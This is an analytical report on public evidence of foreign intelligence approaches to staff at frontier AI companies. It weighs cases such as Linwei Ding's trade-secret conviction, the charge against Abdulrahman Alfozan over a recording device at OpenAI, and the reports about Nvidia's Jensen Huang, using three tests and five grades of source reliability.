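# Public evidence on intelligence approaches to frontier AI staff, and how reliable it is

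## What counts as an intelligence approach to an AI employee, and how can a claim of one be judged?

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek, develop the most capable general AI models. Since 2023 journalists, counterintelligence agencies, former insiders and the companies themselves have warned that foreign intelligence services are trying to reach these companies' staff. Plenty of public evidence shows that foreign states, or people acting for their benefit, want what AI companies know. In January 2026, for instance, a federal jury convicted the former Google engineer Linwei Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft, as Axios reported in *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for China* (2026). There is much less public evidence of a foreign service contacting a named employee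 of a frontier AI company.

The nearest published account comes from an anonymous engineer in Google's AI division, who told the New York Times that a woman approached him at a New York gym in 2026 and later suggested lunch near his hotel. He reported her to Google's security team and later heard that she was most likely a spy. The news agency IANS, which summarised the Times report in *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026), wrote that a second person confirmed the account.

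AI employees have access and knowledge that a state might want. Some can reach a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without paying to train it. Others know the training methods, including the ones that failed, and much of this knowledge isn't written down, so stealing files would not capture it. Staff also know their company's plans and which colleagues have access to what, are unhappy, or are about to leave. Even a list of names would help an intelligence service decide whom to contact next.

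### What an approach is, and what it is not

An intelligence approach is a contact that a state's intelligence service makes, directly or through someone else, to gain information, access or cooperation from a person. It counts even if the target ignores it. It also counts if nobody asks for a secret, since a service may spend months on cultivation, or building a relationship with the target before asking for anything sensitive. Two forms come up often in reports about Silicon Valley. A fake recruiter poses as a headhunter, employer or consultancy to make contact, and a honeypot uses romance or sex to gain access to a person or leverage over them.

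News reports often describe five other things as "spying on AI companies". All five happen, and some are serious crimes, but none is in itself an intelligence approach.

Insider theft occurs when an employee takes secrets, whether or not an outside service made contact. Ding's case is an example. Tucker (2024) reported for the Associated Press that, according to the indictment, Ding had founded a startup in China without telling Google. To prove economic espionage, prosecutors must show that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or its agents, but they need not show that an intelligence officer spoke to the defendant.

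Hacking targets machines and accounts. Deceptive e-mails blur the line because they go to a person, but if the sender only wants that person to open a file that infects a computer, this is hacking with a human step. Physical surveillance (following people, watching buildings, planting microphones) can also yield a great deal of information without anyone speaking to the target. In one example, mentioned in Constantin's *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (2026), prosecutors have charged a Russian with stalking staff of Palantir, a data-analysis company.

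Someone who applies for a job under a false identity is trying to become an employee rather than approach one. Anthropic told investors in its stock-market filing, which Constantin quotes, that such applicants have targeted it and that it expects more of them. An applicant of this kind may work for a state or may just want the salary.

Ordinary recruiting by rivals or foreign firms is the hardest of the five to separate from an approach, because an honest headhunter also flatters people, offers them money and asks what they are working on. The case of Abdulrahman Alfozan, a former OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, shows the difficulty. Prosecutors allege that a member of the Saudi royal family was in frequent contact with him through 2025 and 2026 about a job on a planned AI project in Saudi Arabia, according to Bot Mutiny's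 *OpenAI Engineer Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026), a summary of a WIRED report. A government can openly and lawfully try to hire its own citizens back. The contact would be an intelligence approach only if it was made by or for an intelligence service that wanted access, information or cooperation, and prosecutors have not charged Alfozan with acting for a foreign government.

### Three tests

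A claim of an intelligence approach to frontier AI staff is therefore true only if the contact happened, a foreign intelligence service was behind it, and the target worked at a frontier AI company at the time.

Strong evidence on one of these questions does not help answer the others. The Ding verdict established that an engineer took Google's files, but left open whether any intelligence service had made contact. In the OpenAI case, the accused, Alfozan, did work at a frontier company. The Justice Department described a device concealed in toilet paper and camera footage of Alfozan near the room in *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Alfozan has pleaded not guilty. There is far less evidence of a link to a state. A judge granted bail in late November because there was insufficient evidence of spying for the Saudi government, according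 to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

A case can also involve a named intelligence service but no AI staff. In 2025 the Justice Department charged two people with acting for the Chinese government and alleged that they had helped the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, look for recruits in the US military. Nvidia is a closer call because it sells the chips on which AI companies train their models, but it falls outside the definition of a frontier AI company used here. The reports that a Chinese intelligence asset targeted its former chief executive, Jensen Huang, would therefore fail the third test even if they are right. Huang has told House committee leaders that he did not believe the woman in question was a spy, and China's foreign ministry has called the allegation unsubstantiated.

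A fuller case comes from social media. In 2019, US prosecutors charged two former Twitter employees and a Saudi national with helping the Saudi government spy on dissidents who used the network, as Burnson reported in *Ex-Twitter Employees Charged in Saudi Government Spy Plot* (2019). The complaint included the state, the insiders and a person outside the company. Neither the Ding case nor the charge against Alfozan includes all three.

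### Five source grades

The other half of the judgement is how well each answer is supported. Five grades are enough for the public record on AI companies.

| Source grade | What stands behind the claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proved in court or admitted | A verdict, a guilty plea, or an admission by the person concerned | Ding's theft of Google files |
| Charged or sworn | An indictment, a criminal complaint or a sworn statement | The recording device at OpenAI |
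| Stated on the record | A named person, company or agency | Anthropic on applicants with false identities |
| Anonymous | A source whom the reporter knows and the reader does not | The Google engineer at the gym, in the New York Times |
| Second-hand | An outlet that repeats another outlet's report | The same story in IANS |

A grade describes how well a claim is supported, not the probability that it is true. People who are charged are sometimes acquitted, and an anonymous engineer's account may be accurate. The third grade doesn't guarantee much by itself, because sources who speak on the record can still have an interest in the answer, such as a company that wants tighter export controls or a consultant who sells security training.

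Each claim in a story also gets its own grade. In the gym account, the engineer's own experience supports the claim that a woman approached him. The claim that she was a spy depends on an attribution whose reasons are not public. An attribution is a reasoned finding that a particular state was behind a contact or an attack. It may be sound even if its reasons are unpublished, but outsiders cannot check them.

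Repeating a claim does not raise its grade. *NVIDIA is investigating reports that CEO Jensen Huang was the target* (MacDonald, 2026) cited the New York Times and the Financial Times for the link between Huang and a suspected spy, and a hundred articles that did the same would still rest on two newspapers. Details can also change as a story is retold. The Indian broadcaster NDTV's retelling of a Times of London story about seduction in Silicon Valley included a former counterintelligence officer's account of a Russian woman who married an American aerospace engineer. A reader who remembers only the headline will probably recall this as a case about AI.

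### An invented example: the paid call

Suppose a consultancy with a presentable website messages an engineer on a model-training team through a professional networking site, offering $500 for an hour's call about trends in AI. Legitimate firms routinely arrange such calls for investors, so the offer alone is very weak evidence of an intelligence approach.

The message, the sender's account and the date are enough to show that somebody wrote to the engineer. But the case for an approach depends mostly on what came next, including whether the engineer took the call, who was on the other end and what they wanted to know. A screenshot of the first message cannot show any of this. Nextgov/FCW's *Now accepting applications — for classified intel*, an article about the targeting of US government staff, describes a June 2024 Army notice on how such contacts develop. According to the notice, the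 questions seem harmless at first and grow more sensitive over time, and the pay can be out of proportion to the work, such as $1,000 for a two-page paper. For the engineer, this might mean a first call about published research and a fourth about the size of the next training run. To establish cultivation, an investigator would need records of all the calls and payments.

The second test takes most of the work. An investigator would start by checking whether the consultancy is a registered company, whether its staff and clients exist, and who set up its website and when. Analysts at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, did this for a network of fake firms that had sought out former federal employees, and judged that the network was likely tied to China. One of them, Max Lesser, later found more than 100 websites in a wider network. According to Nextgov/FCW,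 that network included sites registered in China, with Chinese language packs in their administrative software, although some of the sites implied an address in Boston, Britain or Germany. The news page of one supposed consultancy carried text that appeared to be copied directly from The Hill, a Washington newspaper.

If the engineer's consultancy had the same features, it would be reasonable to think that the site's builders worked in China or at least in Chinese, but the features wouldn't show who employed them. A swindler, a rival AI company, or a research shop that sells gossip to investors could have built the site. Linking it to an intelligence service would take a different kind of evidence, such as a payment from an account that investigators have already tied to a service, intercepted messages, or a confession. Agencies sometimes have such evidence and keep it secret.

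The engineer passes the third test, having been employed by a frontier company when the message arrived. A university researcher, a chip supplier's employee or someone who had left the company the month before would not pass. It would still help to know how the sender chose the engineer. If the same text went to every profile that mentions machine learning, the message is weak evidence of interest in that particular company. A request fitted to the engineer's own project would be stronger evidence. One of the fake firms asked a former State Department official for a paid analysis of US policy plans for Venezuela, weeks before the American operation there. The official told Nextgov/FCW, "They knew their target well here."

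The engineer's case could reach the public at any of the five grades. If the engineer reports the message to the company's security team, that is a suspicious contact report, and the public may never hear of it. If the engineer talks to a journalist without giving a name, the claim is anonymous. If an FBI agent describes the calls in an affidavit, the claim is sworn. Even the best-documented version would not establish a base rate, either the share of frontier AI staff whom an intelligence service approaches in a given period or the share of unsolicited contacts that come from a state.

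### The public record since 2023

The main items range from a new government task force to the gym encounter. Only two involve an outsider in contact with an employee of a frontier AI company: the Alfozan case, through the Saudi royal's alleged job offer, and the Google engineer's account.

- Early 2023: the Biden administration creates the Disruptive Technology Strike Force to fight technology theft. The Trump administration later disbands it, according to IANS.
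- March 2024: a grand jury indicts Ding on four counts of trade-secret theft, as the Justice Department announces in *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*.
- April 2025: the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, a US agency, warns current and former government employees about fake consultancies and headhunters, according to Nextgov/FCW.
- September 2025: Nextgov/FCW first reports on the network of fake firms.
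- January 2026: the jury convicts Ding.
- July 2026: former officials tell the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies have not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology, as DiMolfetta reports in *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026).
- 9 October 2026: federal agents arrest Alfozan. By 3 December Alfozan is free on a $1 million bond and prosecutors are asking a judge to revoke the release, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*.
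- 16 October 2026: The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026) describes counterintelligence training at OpenAI and other firms, including lessons on honeypots.
- 8 November 2026: Nvidia's board announces an investigation into reports that a foreign intelligence effort targeted Huang, according to the Associated Press in *Nvidia investigates whether CEO Jensen Huang was targeted by Chinese spy* (2026). Huang resigns within days.
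- 14 November 2026: Ma, in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (2026), counts 33 counterintelligence hires at Anthropic so far in the year, against 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024.
- 24 November 2026: the Financial Times reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and Anthropic from the US intelligence community, according to Constantin.
- 2 December 2026: the New York Times publishes the Google engineer's account.

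## What have criminal cases shown about spying inside AI companies, and how often have such cases failed?

At least three US criminal cases since 2023 concern secrets at Google or OpenAI. Prosecutors have not proved in any of them that a foreign intelligence service approached an employee. In the best-known case, against Linwei Ding, the judge in August 2026 threw out the seven economic espionage convictions that the jury had returned in January, but left the seven convictions for trade-secret theft in place.

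Three cases are too few to give a failure rate. The Justice Department's China Initiative prosecutions, brought between 2018 and 2022, are older and mostly unrelated to AI, but they are numerous enough to give a rough idea of how such charges fare.

### Linwei Ding

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its supercomputing data centres. From May 2022 he copied text from internal documents into the notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. This method helped him avoid immediate detection. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), the files described the design of Google's own AI chips, the systems that link thousands of them into one machine, and the software that distributes work across them. The secrets concerned the equipment used to train models and did not include any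 model's weights.

Published figures for the size of Ding's theft differ. The indictment gives a figure of more than 1,000 files, and *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the Department of Justice's announcement of the verdict, gives more than two thousand pages. *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*, from Courthouse News, gives 1,255 documents and an estimated 14,000 pages. The larger totals probably cover everything Ding transferred, and the smaller ones only what prosecutors called trade secrets.

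Ding's contact with the Chinese firms looks like recruitment followed by a business venture of his own. Around 13 June 2022 the chief executive of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi, an early-stage technology company, began e-mailing him. According to the e-mails, the chief executive had offered him the post of chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800), with a bonus and shares. Ding had made his first upload about three weeks earlier, on 21 May, but the two may already have been in touch by then. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, the thefts began while a Chinese company was courting him. In late October 2022 he went to China for five months, where he joined meetings to raise money for Rongshu.

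After that, Ding initiated much of the contact himself. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan, and applied to MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up programme whose affiliate later took a 7% stake in the company. He pitched the company to investors in Beijing that November. In December, while he was in China again, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google entrance to make it look as if he was at work. He also applied to a talent programme in Shanghai, one of several through which the Chinese state offers salaries, research funds or laboratory space to people who bring knowledge from abroad. His application is the closest the published case comes to showing contact with the Chinese state.

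No intelligence officer appears in the indictment's chronology of these dealings. That is fairly good evidence that prosecutors had no evidence of such contact to present, because a message from an officer would have been the easiest way to prove what they later failed to prove. It isn't conclusive, because agencies sometimes keep evidence out of court to protect a source, and an executive can pass on a state's wishes without mentioning the state.

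Before the trial, Ding argued that prosecutors could not charge him with espionage because no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025) reported that Judge Vince Chhabria disagreed. He held that the statute applies if the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, even if the defendant never disclosed the secrets to anyone. The benefit can be reputational, strategic or tactical.

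Chhabria already thought it "dubious" that Ding had meant to benefit the Chinese state rather than to take an opportunity it offered him. He gave more weight to an internal company memo about selling services to public universities and city governments. At trial, prosecutors used the talent application, Ding's investor presentations, which cited national AI policies, and evidence that he planned to help two state-controlled entities with a supercomputer and custom chips. The jury took three hours to convict him on all fourteen counts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

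The espionage convictions then failed because prosecutors had told the jury that the theft ran from May 2022 to April 2023, but their evidence that Ding wanted to work with state entities came from the following autumn. Courthouse News reported that at a hearing in June 2026, Judge Chhabria said it was very hard to conclude what Ding had intended in April from what he did in September or October. The prosecutors argued that Ding's download of the files to his own laptop in December 2023 was part of the same crime. Chhabria replied that they had never presented the download to the jury as a theft.

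On 29 June Chhabria upheld Ding's theft convictions, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial*, 2026). On 20 August he acquitted Ding of economic espionage because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government (Miller, *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction*, 2026).

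To convict Ding of economic espionage, prosecutors had to prove what he intended or knew while he was copying the files, not that he was working for China. Some coverage made the ruling sound broader than it was, such as The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*, which reported that prosecutors never proved he was working for China. The judge also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Adams and Brown (2026), in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, conclude that even a defendant's ineptitude can undermine proof of intent to help a foreign government. A professional intelligence service does seem less likely to have directed a clumsy theft, although such services sometimes recruit clumsy people.

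On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and almost $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Each espionage count carried a maximum sentence of 15 years. By October Ding was appealing against his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

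That month the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three related investment entities. ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reported that China strongly opposed them. The sanctions law applies to foreign persons who engage in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets, so the sanctions add no evidence of a link to Chinese intelligence.

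Official and press accounts of the case need checking against its later history. After the verdict, Roman Rozhavsky, an assistant director of the FBI, said Ding had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government" and called the case the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges, but that conviction lasted less than seven months. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), published in October, still described Ding as convicted of economic espionage. Accounts also differ on the fine, which is $2,500 in Miller and $25,000 in Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026).

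### Abdulrahman Alfozan

The case against Abdulrahman Alfozan looks more like traditional spying than Ding's does, but no jury has heard it. Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national, joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. On 30 September 2026, staff found a recording device plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, cameras elsewhere in the offices had recorded Alfozan nearly a dozen times that month near the room, which he was not authorised to use. OpenAI then put a camera in the room, and it filmed him checking behind the television. Security staff also opened a bag he had left in another room and found his wallet, identification and a second, similar device.

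*FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) gives further details from an FBI agent's affidavit. In late September, someone used a chatbot account linked to Alfozan's wife to ask for help building a continuous audio recorder with live listening and an encrypted memory card, and later a second and third unit. Prosecutors have not charged his wife. About six weeks earlier, Alfozan had allegedly asked an internal OpenAI assistant which rooms held six or more people and where the company usually met outside partners. The device was a thumb-sized circuit board with a microphone and a memory card, made by a company in Shenzhen. OpenAI could not recover or decrypt any files from the card, so nobody outside the investigation knows whether the device recorded a conversation.

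Prosecutors charged Alfozan with one count under the federal Wiretap Act, for using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications. The maximum sentence is five years. As the defence has pointed out, they have not charged him with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent. This doesn't prove that they lack evidence for those charges. Alfozan had a flight to Saudi Arabia booked for 12 October, three days after his arrest, so they had reason to start with whatever they could charge quickly, and they can add counts later, as they did with Ding. But they can win a conviction on the current charge without showing who else, if anyone, the recordings were for.

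OpenAI called the device sophisticated and designed to evade detection, and told the Associated Press that it had evidence of a plan to place others around the building. It also said it had used its own models to trace the device to Alfozan before referring the matter to the FBI and dismissing him. The company said it had no indication "at this time" that he had inappropriately accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. OpenAI is in a good position to check its access logs, though its wording leaves room for later findings.

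It is harder to assess whether the device was sophisticated, as described. Anyone can buy a board of this kind, and if the affidavit is right, a chatbot helped with the rest. One would expect a person acting alone to use home-made equipment, but an intelligence service that wanted nothing traceable to itself might use it too, so the hardware is weak evidence of who was behind the recording.

In the Justice Department's press release on the arrest, Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, spoke of protecting American intellectual property from "foreign threats". Kash Patel, the FBI director, called protecting this technology one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities. Attorney General Todd Blanche, quoted by Tucker, described an alleged attempt "by a Saudi national" to steal sensitive communications. None of the three claimed in these remarks that Saudi Arabia ordered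 the recording, but a reader could easily take them that way. The complaint contains no explanation of what Alfozan wanted to do with the recordings.

Most of the evidence about Saudi Arabia came out days later, when prosecutors argued against bail. Their filings quoted messages between Alfozan and the member of the royal family who was allegedly recruiting him. In one from May 2026, which Bot Mutiny quoted from WIRED's report, the royal wrote that Saudi Arabia needed Alfozan more than the United States did. Alfozan allegedly answered "100", which prosecutors took as agreement. He also wrote that he would not leave OpenAI until his stock had vested, according to the Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026). Prosecutors said that after the arrest a Saudi military official paid for one-way tickets for Alfozan's wife and young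 son, and the Saudi consulate offered to help fund his release through a bail bonds firm.

Alfozan's lawyers argued in their filings that the travel was for roughly two months of paternity leave, and that he had bought the family's original tickets more than two weeks before the devices were allegedly installed. They added that he had lived in the United States for 15 years and had a citizenship interview the following month.

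The bail filings were about whether Alfozan would flee, so they are weaker evidence on whether he was spying for someone. Consulates help citizens who are under arrest, and the job offer may have been ordinary recruiting. A military official buying plane tickets for an arrested man's family is less ordinary, but this happened after the arrest, and nothing in the reported filings connects the official to the recorder.

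Prosecutors date the recruiting messages to "throughout 2025 and 2026", so some may have come before Alfozan joined OpenAI. Before OpenAI, he worked at Meta and then at a start-up, according to New York Times reporting relayed in Slashdot's *More Details on Arrested Saudi OpenAI Employee* (2026). The May 2026 message clearly reached him while he was at OpenAI.

On 19 October Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan held until trial and expressed concern about his ties to Saudi Arabia. In late November Alfozan was granted bail for lack of evidence that he had spied for the Saudi government, a decision prosecutors were still trying to reverse on 3 December. A bail ruling does not decide guilt, and the FBI may have evidence that it hasn't yet brought to court. But prosecutors trying to keep him in jail had a strong incentive to present any evidence of Saudi direction, and what they presented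 was not enough to prevent bail.

### The Ghandali sisters and Mohammadjavad Khosravi

In February 2026 federal prosecutors in California announced charges against Samaneh Ghandali, her sister Soroor Ghandali and Samaneh's husband, Mohammadjavad Khosravi. The charges were conspiracy to steal trade secrets from Google and other technology companies, theft and attempted theft of trade secrets, and obstruction of justice. Both sisters had worked at Google.

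According to the Justice Department's announcement, the three moved confidential files, including material on processor security and cryptography, to outside accounts and personal devices. Prosecutors also alleged that Samaneh Ghandali photographed Khosravi's work screen the night before the couple travelled to Iran in December 2023, and that the photographs were opened in Iran on a device linked to her. These are allegations, and the law presumes all three innocent.

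The alleged link to Iran is that the files went there. Someone can open a photograph in Iran without giving it to the Iranian state, and none of the charges requires proof that a foreign government was involved. The announcement did not describe an approach by an Iranian intelligence officer. The Google secrets in the case concerned phone processors, so the sisters count as frontier AI staff only in the broad sense that their employer develops frontier models.

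In another dispute over a frontier company's secrets, the alleged beneficiary was an American rival rather than a foreign state. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, filed a civil suit accusing a former engineer of taking secrets about its Grok chatbot before a planned move to OpenAI.

### The China Initiative and wrongful suspicion

The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to pursue economic espionage and trade-secret theft that benefited China. The department never published criteria for including a case, so journalists compiled their own lists. In December 2021, MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases with about 150 defendants. Only about a quarter of the cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, which covers both espionage for a foreign government and ordinary trade-secret theft. A growing share involved academics accused of failing to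 disclose Chinese posts or funding.

By then courts had convicted about a quarter of the defendants. Many of the rest were awaiting trial or were in China, out of reach, so their cases cannot all be counted as failures. Still, the results fell far short of a record of proven spying. Bloomberg News examined 50 indictments from the department's web page that same month and found that a fifth alleged economic espionage. Only three included a claim that someone had handed secrets to Chinese agents.

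Several of the cases against academics failed. In January 2021 federal agents arrested Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, on charges that included wire fraud, for allegedly hiding ties to China from the Department of Energy. Prosecutors dropped the case a year later. They had received new information about whether the alleged omissions would have mattered to the department's grant review, and concluded that they could no longer prove the charges. Anming Hu, a professor at the University of Tennessee, went to trial on similar accusations. The jury could not agree, and the judge acquitted him in September 2021.

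The initiative also included one of the best-documented intelligence approaches to a company engineer. Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, used a false name and a cover organisation to arrange for an engineer at GE Aviation, the aircraft-engine maker, to give a talk at a Chinese university in 2017. The engineer's hosts paid the travel costs. Xu then asked for increasingly sensitive technical information, while the company and the FBI, which had found out about the approach, managed the engineer's replies. Belgian police arrested Xu when he came to meet the engineer in 2018. A jury convicted him in November 2021, and he received a 20-year sentence. The Ding and Alfozan cases lack this sort of evidence, namely an identified officer, messages to the target and a request for secrets.

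MIT Technology Review found that 88% of the individual defendants it counted were of Chinese heritage. That figure alone does not prove bias, because the Chinese state might focus its operations on people with family or professional ties to China. Case outcomes are a better test, because if prosecutors charged everyone on equally strong evidence, cases against defendants of different backgrounds should fail at about the same rate.

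Andrew Kim's *Prosecuting Chinese "Spies"* (2018) compared outcomes for 187 people charged under the Economic Espionage Act between 1997 and 2015. About 22% of the defendants with Asian names were never convicted of espionage or any other serious crime, versus 11% of those with Western names. Kim inferred ethnicity from names, and a failed prosecution doesn't prove innocence, but a twofold difference is hard to explain if the evidence against both groups was equally strong at the start.

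The Justice Department rejected the charge of bias. Matthew Olsen, then the assistant attorney general for national security, ended the initiative in February 2022 after a months-long review. He said he found no decision based on bias or prejudice and that genuine national security concerns had driven the cases. But he conceded that grouping them under one label had encouraged a harmful perception that the department applied a lower standard to conduct connected with China or viewed people with Chinese ties differently. His review drew on information that outsiders do not have, but the department was in effect judging its own work.

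The same concern came up in Ding's case, three years after the initiative ended. In April 2025 Chhabria said he couldn't "shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. Even so, he let the charges go to trial, and in June 2026 he rejected a claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent. Cases outside AI have also continued to fail. In 2026 the Justice Department dropped a 15-year-old case accusing a group of Chinese steel companies of stealing the chemical company DuPont's method for making titanium dioxide. It dropped the case a few days into the trial, according to Law360's *DOJ Drops Trade Secrets Case Against DuPont Rival Mid-Trial*.

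Wrongful suspicion can also make real approaches harder to detect. An engineer of Chinese or Iranian origin who receives an odd message may not report it for fear of becoming a suspect. If enough people stay silent, security teams lose reports from some of the staff a foreign service might be most likely to contact.

Court cases therefore give a skewed picture of intelligence approaches. They can overstate state involvement, because prosecutors sometimes allege a state connection that they cannot prove. They can also undercount approaches, because when an employee ignores or reports a suspicious message, there is no employee to charge, and the sender may be abroad. The cases that reach court are mostly about insiders who allegedly took or recorded something, so they can prove a theft but contain little about who, if anyone, made the first contact.

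The table applies the three tests to the AI-company cases, with Xu's case for comparison.

| Case | Did an outsider make contact? | Was a foreign intelligence service behind it? | Was the target frontier AI staff? | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding | Yes, according to the indictment: a Chinese start-up's chief executive e-mailed him about a job | Not alleged | Yes, a Google engineer who worked on AI data-centre software | Theft convictions stand, espionage convictions overturned; appealing as of October 2026 |
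| Abdulrahman Alfozan | Alleged: a Saudi royal tried to recruit him for an AI venture | Not charged; a judge found insufficient evidence of spying for the Saudi government when granting bail | Yes, an OpenAI engineer from July 2025 | Pleaded not guilty; free on bond on 3 December 2026, with prosecutors seeking to revoke it |
| Samaneh and Soroor Ghandali, Mohammadjavad Khosravi | No approach described in the announcement of the charges | Not charged | Only loosely: the sisters worked at Google, and the Google secrets concerned phone processors | Charged in February 2026 |
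| Xu Yanjun (comparison) | Yes, proved at trial | Yes, Xu was an officer of China's Ministry of State Security | No, the target was an aircraft-engine engineer | Convicted in 2021, sentenced to 20 years in 2022 |

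## What do the Nvidia and Palantir cases add?

In November 2026 commentators began to cite two further cases as signs that spies were targeting the people who build AI. In the first, reports linked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to a suspected Chinese spy. In the second, prosecutors charged a Russian man with stalking Palantir employees. Revell (2026), in *Silicon Valley is 'a center for espionage,' former FBI agent warns*, used the Nvidia case to illustrate the risks to firms that develop AI. Maxwell (2026), in *Russian National Indicted in Alleged Spy Operation Targeting Palo Alto Tech Workers*, presented the Palantir indictment alongside the Nvidia reports and the case against Alfozan.

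Neither company develops frontier models, so both cases fail the third test however the facts turn out. But unlike the cases against Ding and Alfozan, the Nvidia case involves the kind of close personal relationship sought in cultivation, and the Palantir case includes a criminal charge of working for a foreign government.

### Nvidia, from the first report to the House hearing

On 29 October 2026 the New York Times reported that a Chinese espionage operation had targeted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The newspaper cited unnamed people familiar with the matter, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang was targeted by a Chinese spy* (Deutscher, 2026). The suspected spy was Alice Huang, also known as Huang Le, who is not related to Jensen Huang. She was once managing director of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre operator, and reportedly arranged for it to buy about $2 billion of Nvidia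 chips.

US officials first took an interest in Megaspeed because of the chips. About two years earlier, a Commerce Department official had visited one of its data centres in Malaysia and found Nvidia processors still in their boxes. This raised suspicion that Megaspeed meant to ship them elsewhere, and the department opened an investigation. The Justice Department took it over in 2026. According to Times reporting summarised in China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026), surveillance of Alice Huang during the smuggling investigation revealed how close she was to Jensen Huang.

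Nvidia first replied that meeting customers was part of a chief executive's job. Ten days later, Jensen Huang wrote in a letter to staff, published as *A Message to Our Company*, that he had been unfaithful to his wife. He did not name Alice Huang or Megaspeed, and mentioned the national security concerns only as something news reports had raised. The same day, 8 November, Nvidia's board opened an independent investigation. Two days later, the independent directors hired Joon H. Kim, a former acting US attorney in New York, to conduct it.

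On 12 November Nvidia announced, without giving a reason, that Jensen Huang had resigned. Eleven days later the board voted unanimously to bring him back as president, chief executive and director. According to Nolan (2026), in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*, the board had decided that he posed no national security risk, although its chair had said only days before that it did not intend to reinstate him. *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Combs, 2026) notes that the investigation was still going on. The headline of GamesRadar+'s *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* says that the decision followed "input from senior levels of the United States government". His resignation and his return are therefore both weak evidence about whether the suspicions were right.

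On 1 December he answered questions in a closed session with the chairs of two House committees. The Senate Banking Committee had scheduled a public hearing for 3 December.

### Admissions, official statements and anonymous claims

*Nvidia's Huang rejects spy allegations in U.S. congressional hearing* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, collects many of the official statements made around the time of the House session. The table groups the main claims by who made them.

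| Group | Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted by Huang or Nvidia | Jensen Huang was unfaithful to his wife | Jensen Huang, in his letter to staff |
| Admitted by Huang or Nvidia | He had been intimate with Alice Huang | Jensen Huang, to the company, according to China Money Network |
| Admitted by Huang or Nvidia | He met her in the course of business with a customer | An Nvidia spokesperson |
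| Stated on the record by officials | The Justice Department has not concluded whether she was a spy | Attorney General Todd Blanche |
| Stated on the record by officials | Nobody has proved that she was a spy | President Trump |
| Stated on the record by officials | Available reporting does not clearly show that she held sensitive national security information or passed it to China | The CIA, according to Xinhua |
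| Stated on the record by officials | Singapore did not investigate her over alleged ties to China | Singapore's home ministry |
| Attributed to unnamed officials | She was a Chinese intelligence asset | Sources of the New York Times |
| Attributed to unnamed officials | She tried to gather information for China, and Jensen Huang did not know this | Sources of the New York Times |
| Attributed to unnamed officials | Intelligence officials briefed Trump in 2025, and he took no action | Sources of the New York Times |

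The claims that Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence all come from unnamed officials. The on-the-record statements either leave the question open or cast doubt on the claims.

However, some of the officials who spoke openly had reasons to play the matter down. Nvidia's chief, Jensen Huang, is close to Trump and travelled with him to China in May 2026. *Nvidia Intervened in US Government Probe* (Yildirim, 2026) relays a later Times report that Trump had already heard by then that Huang was in a relationship with a suspected spy. Any official who confirmed the suspicion now would raise the question of why the government had let Huang join the trip.

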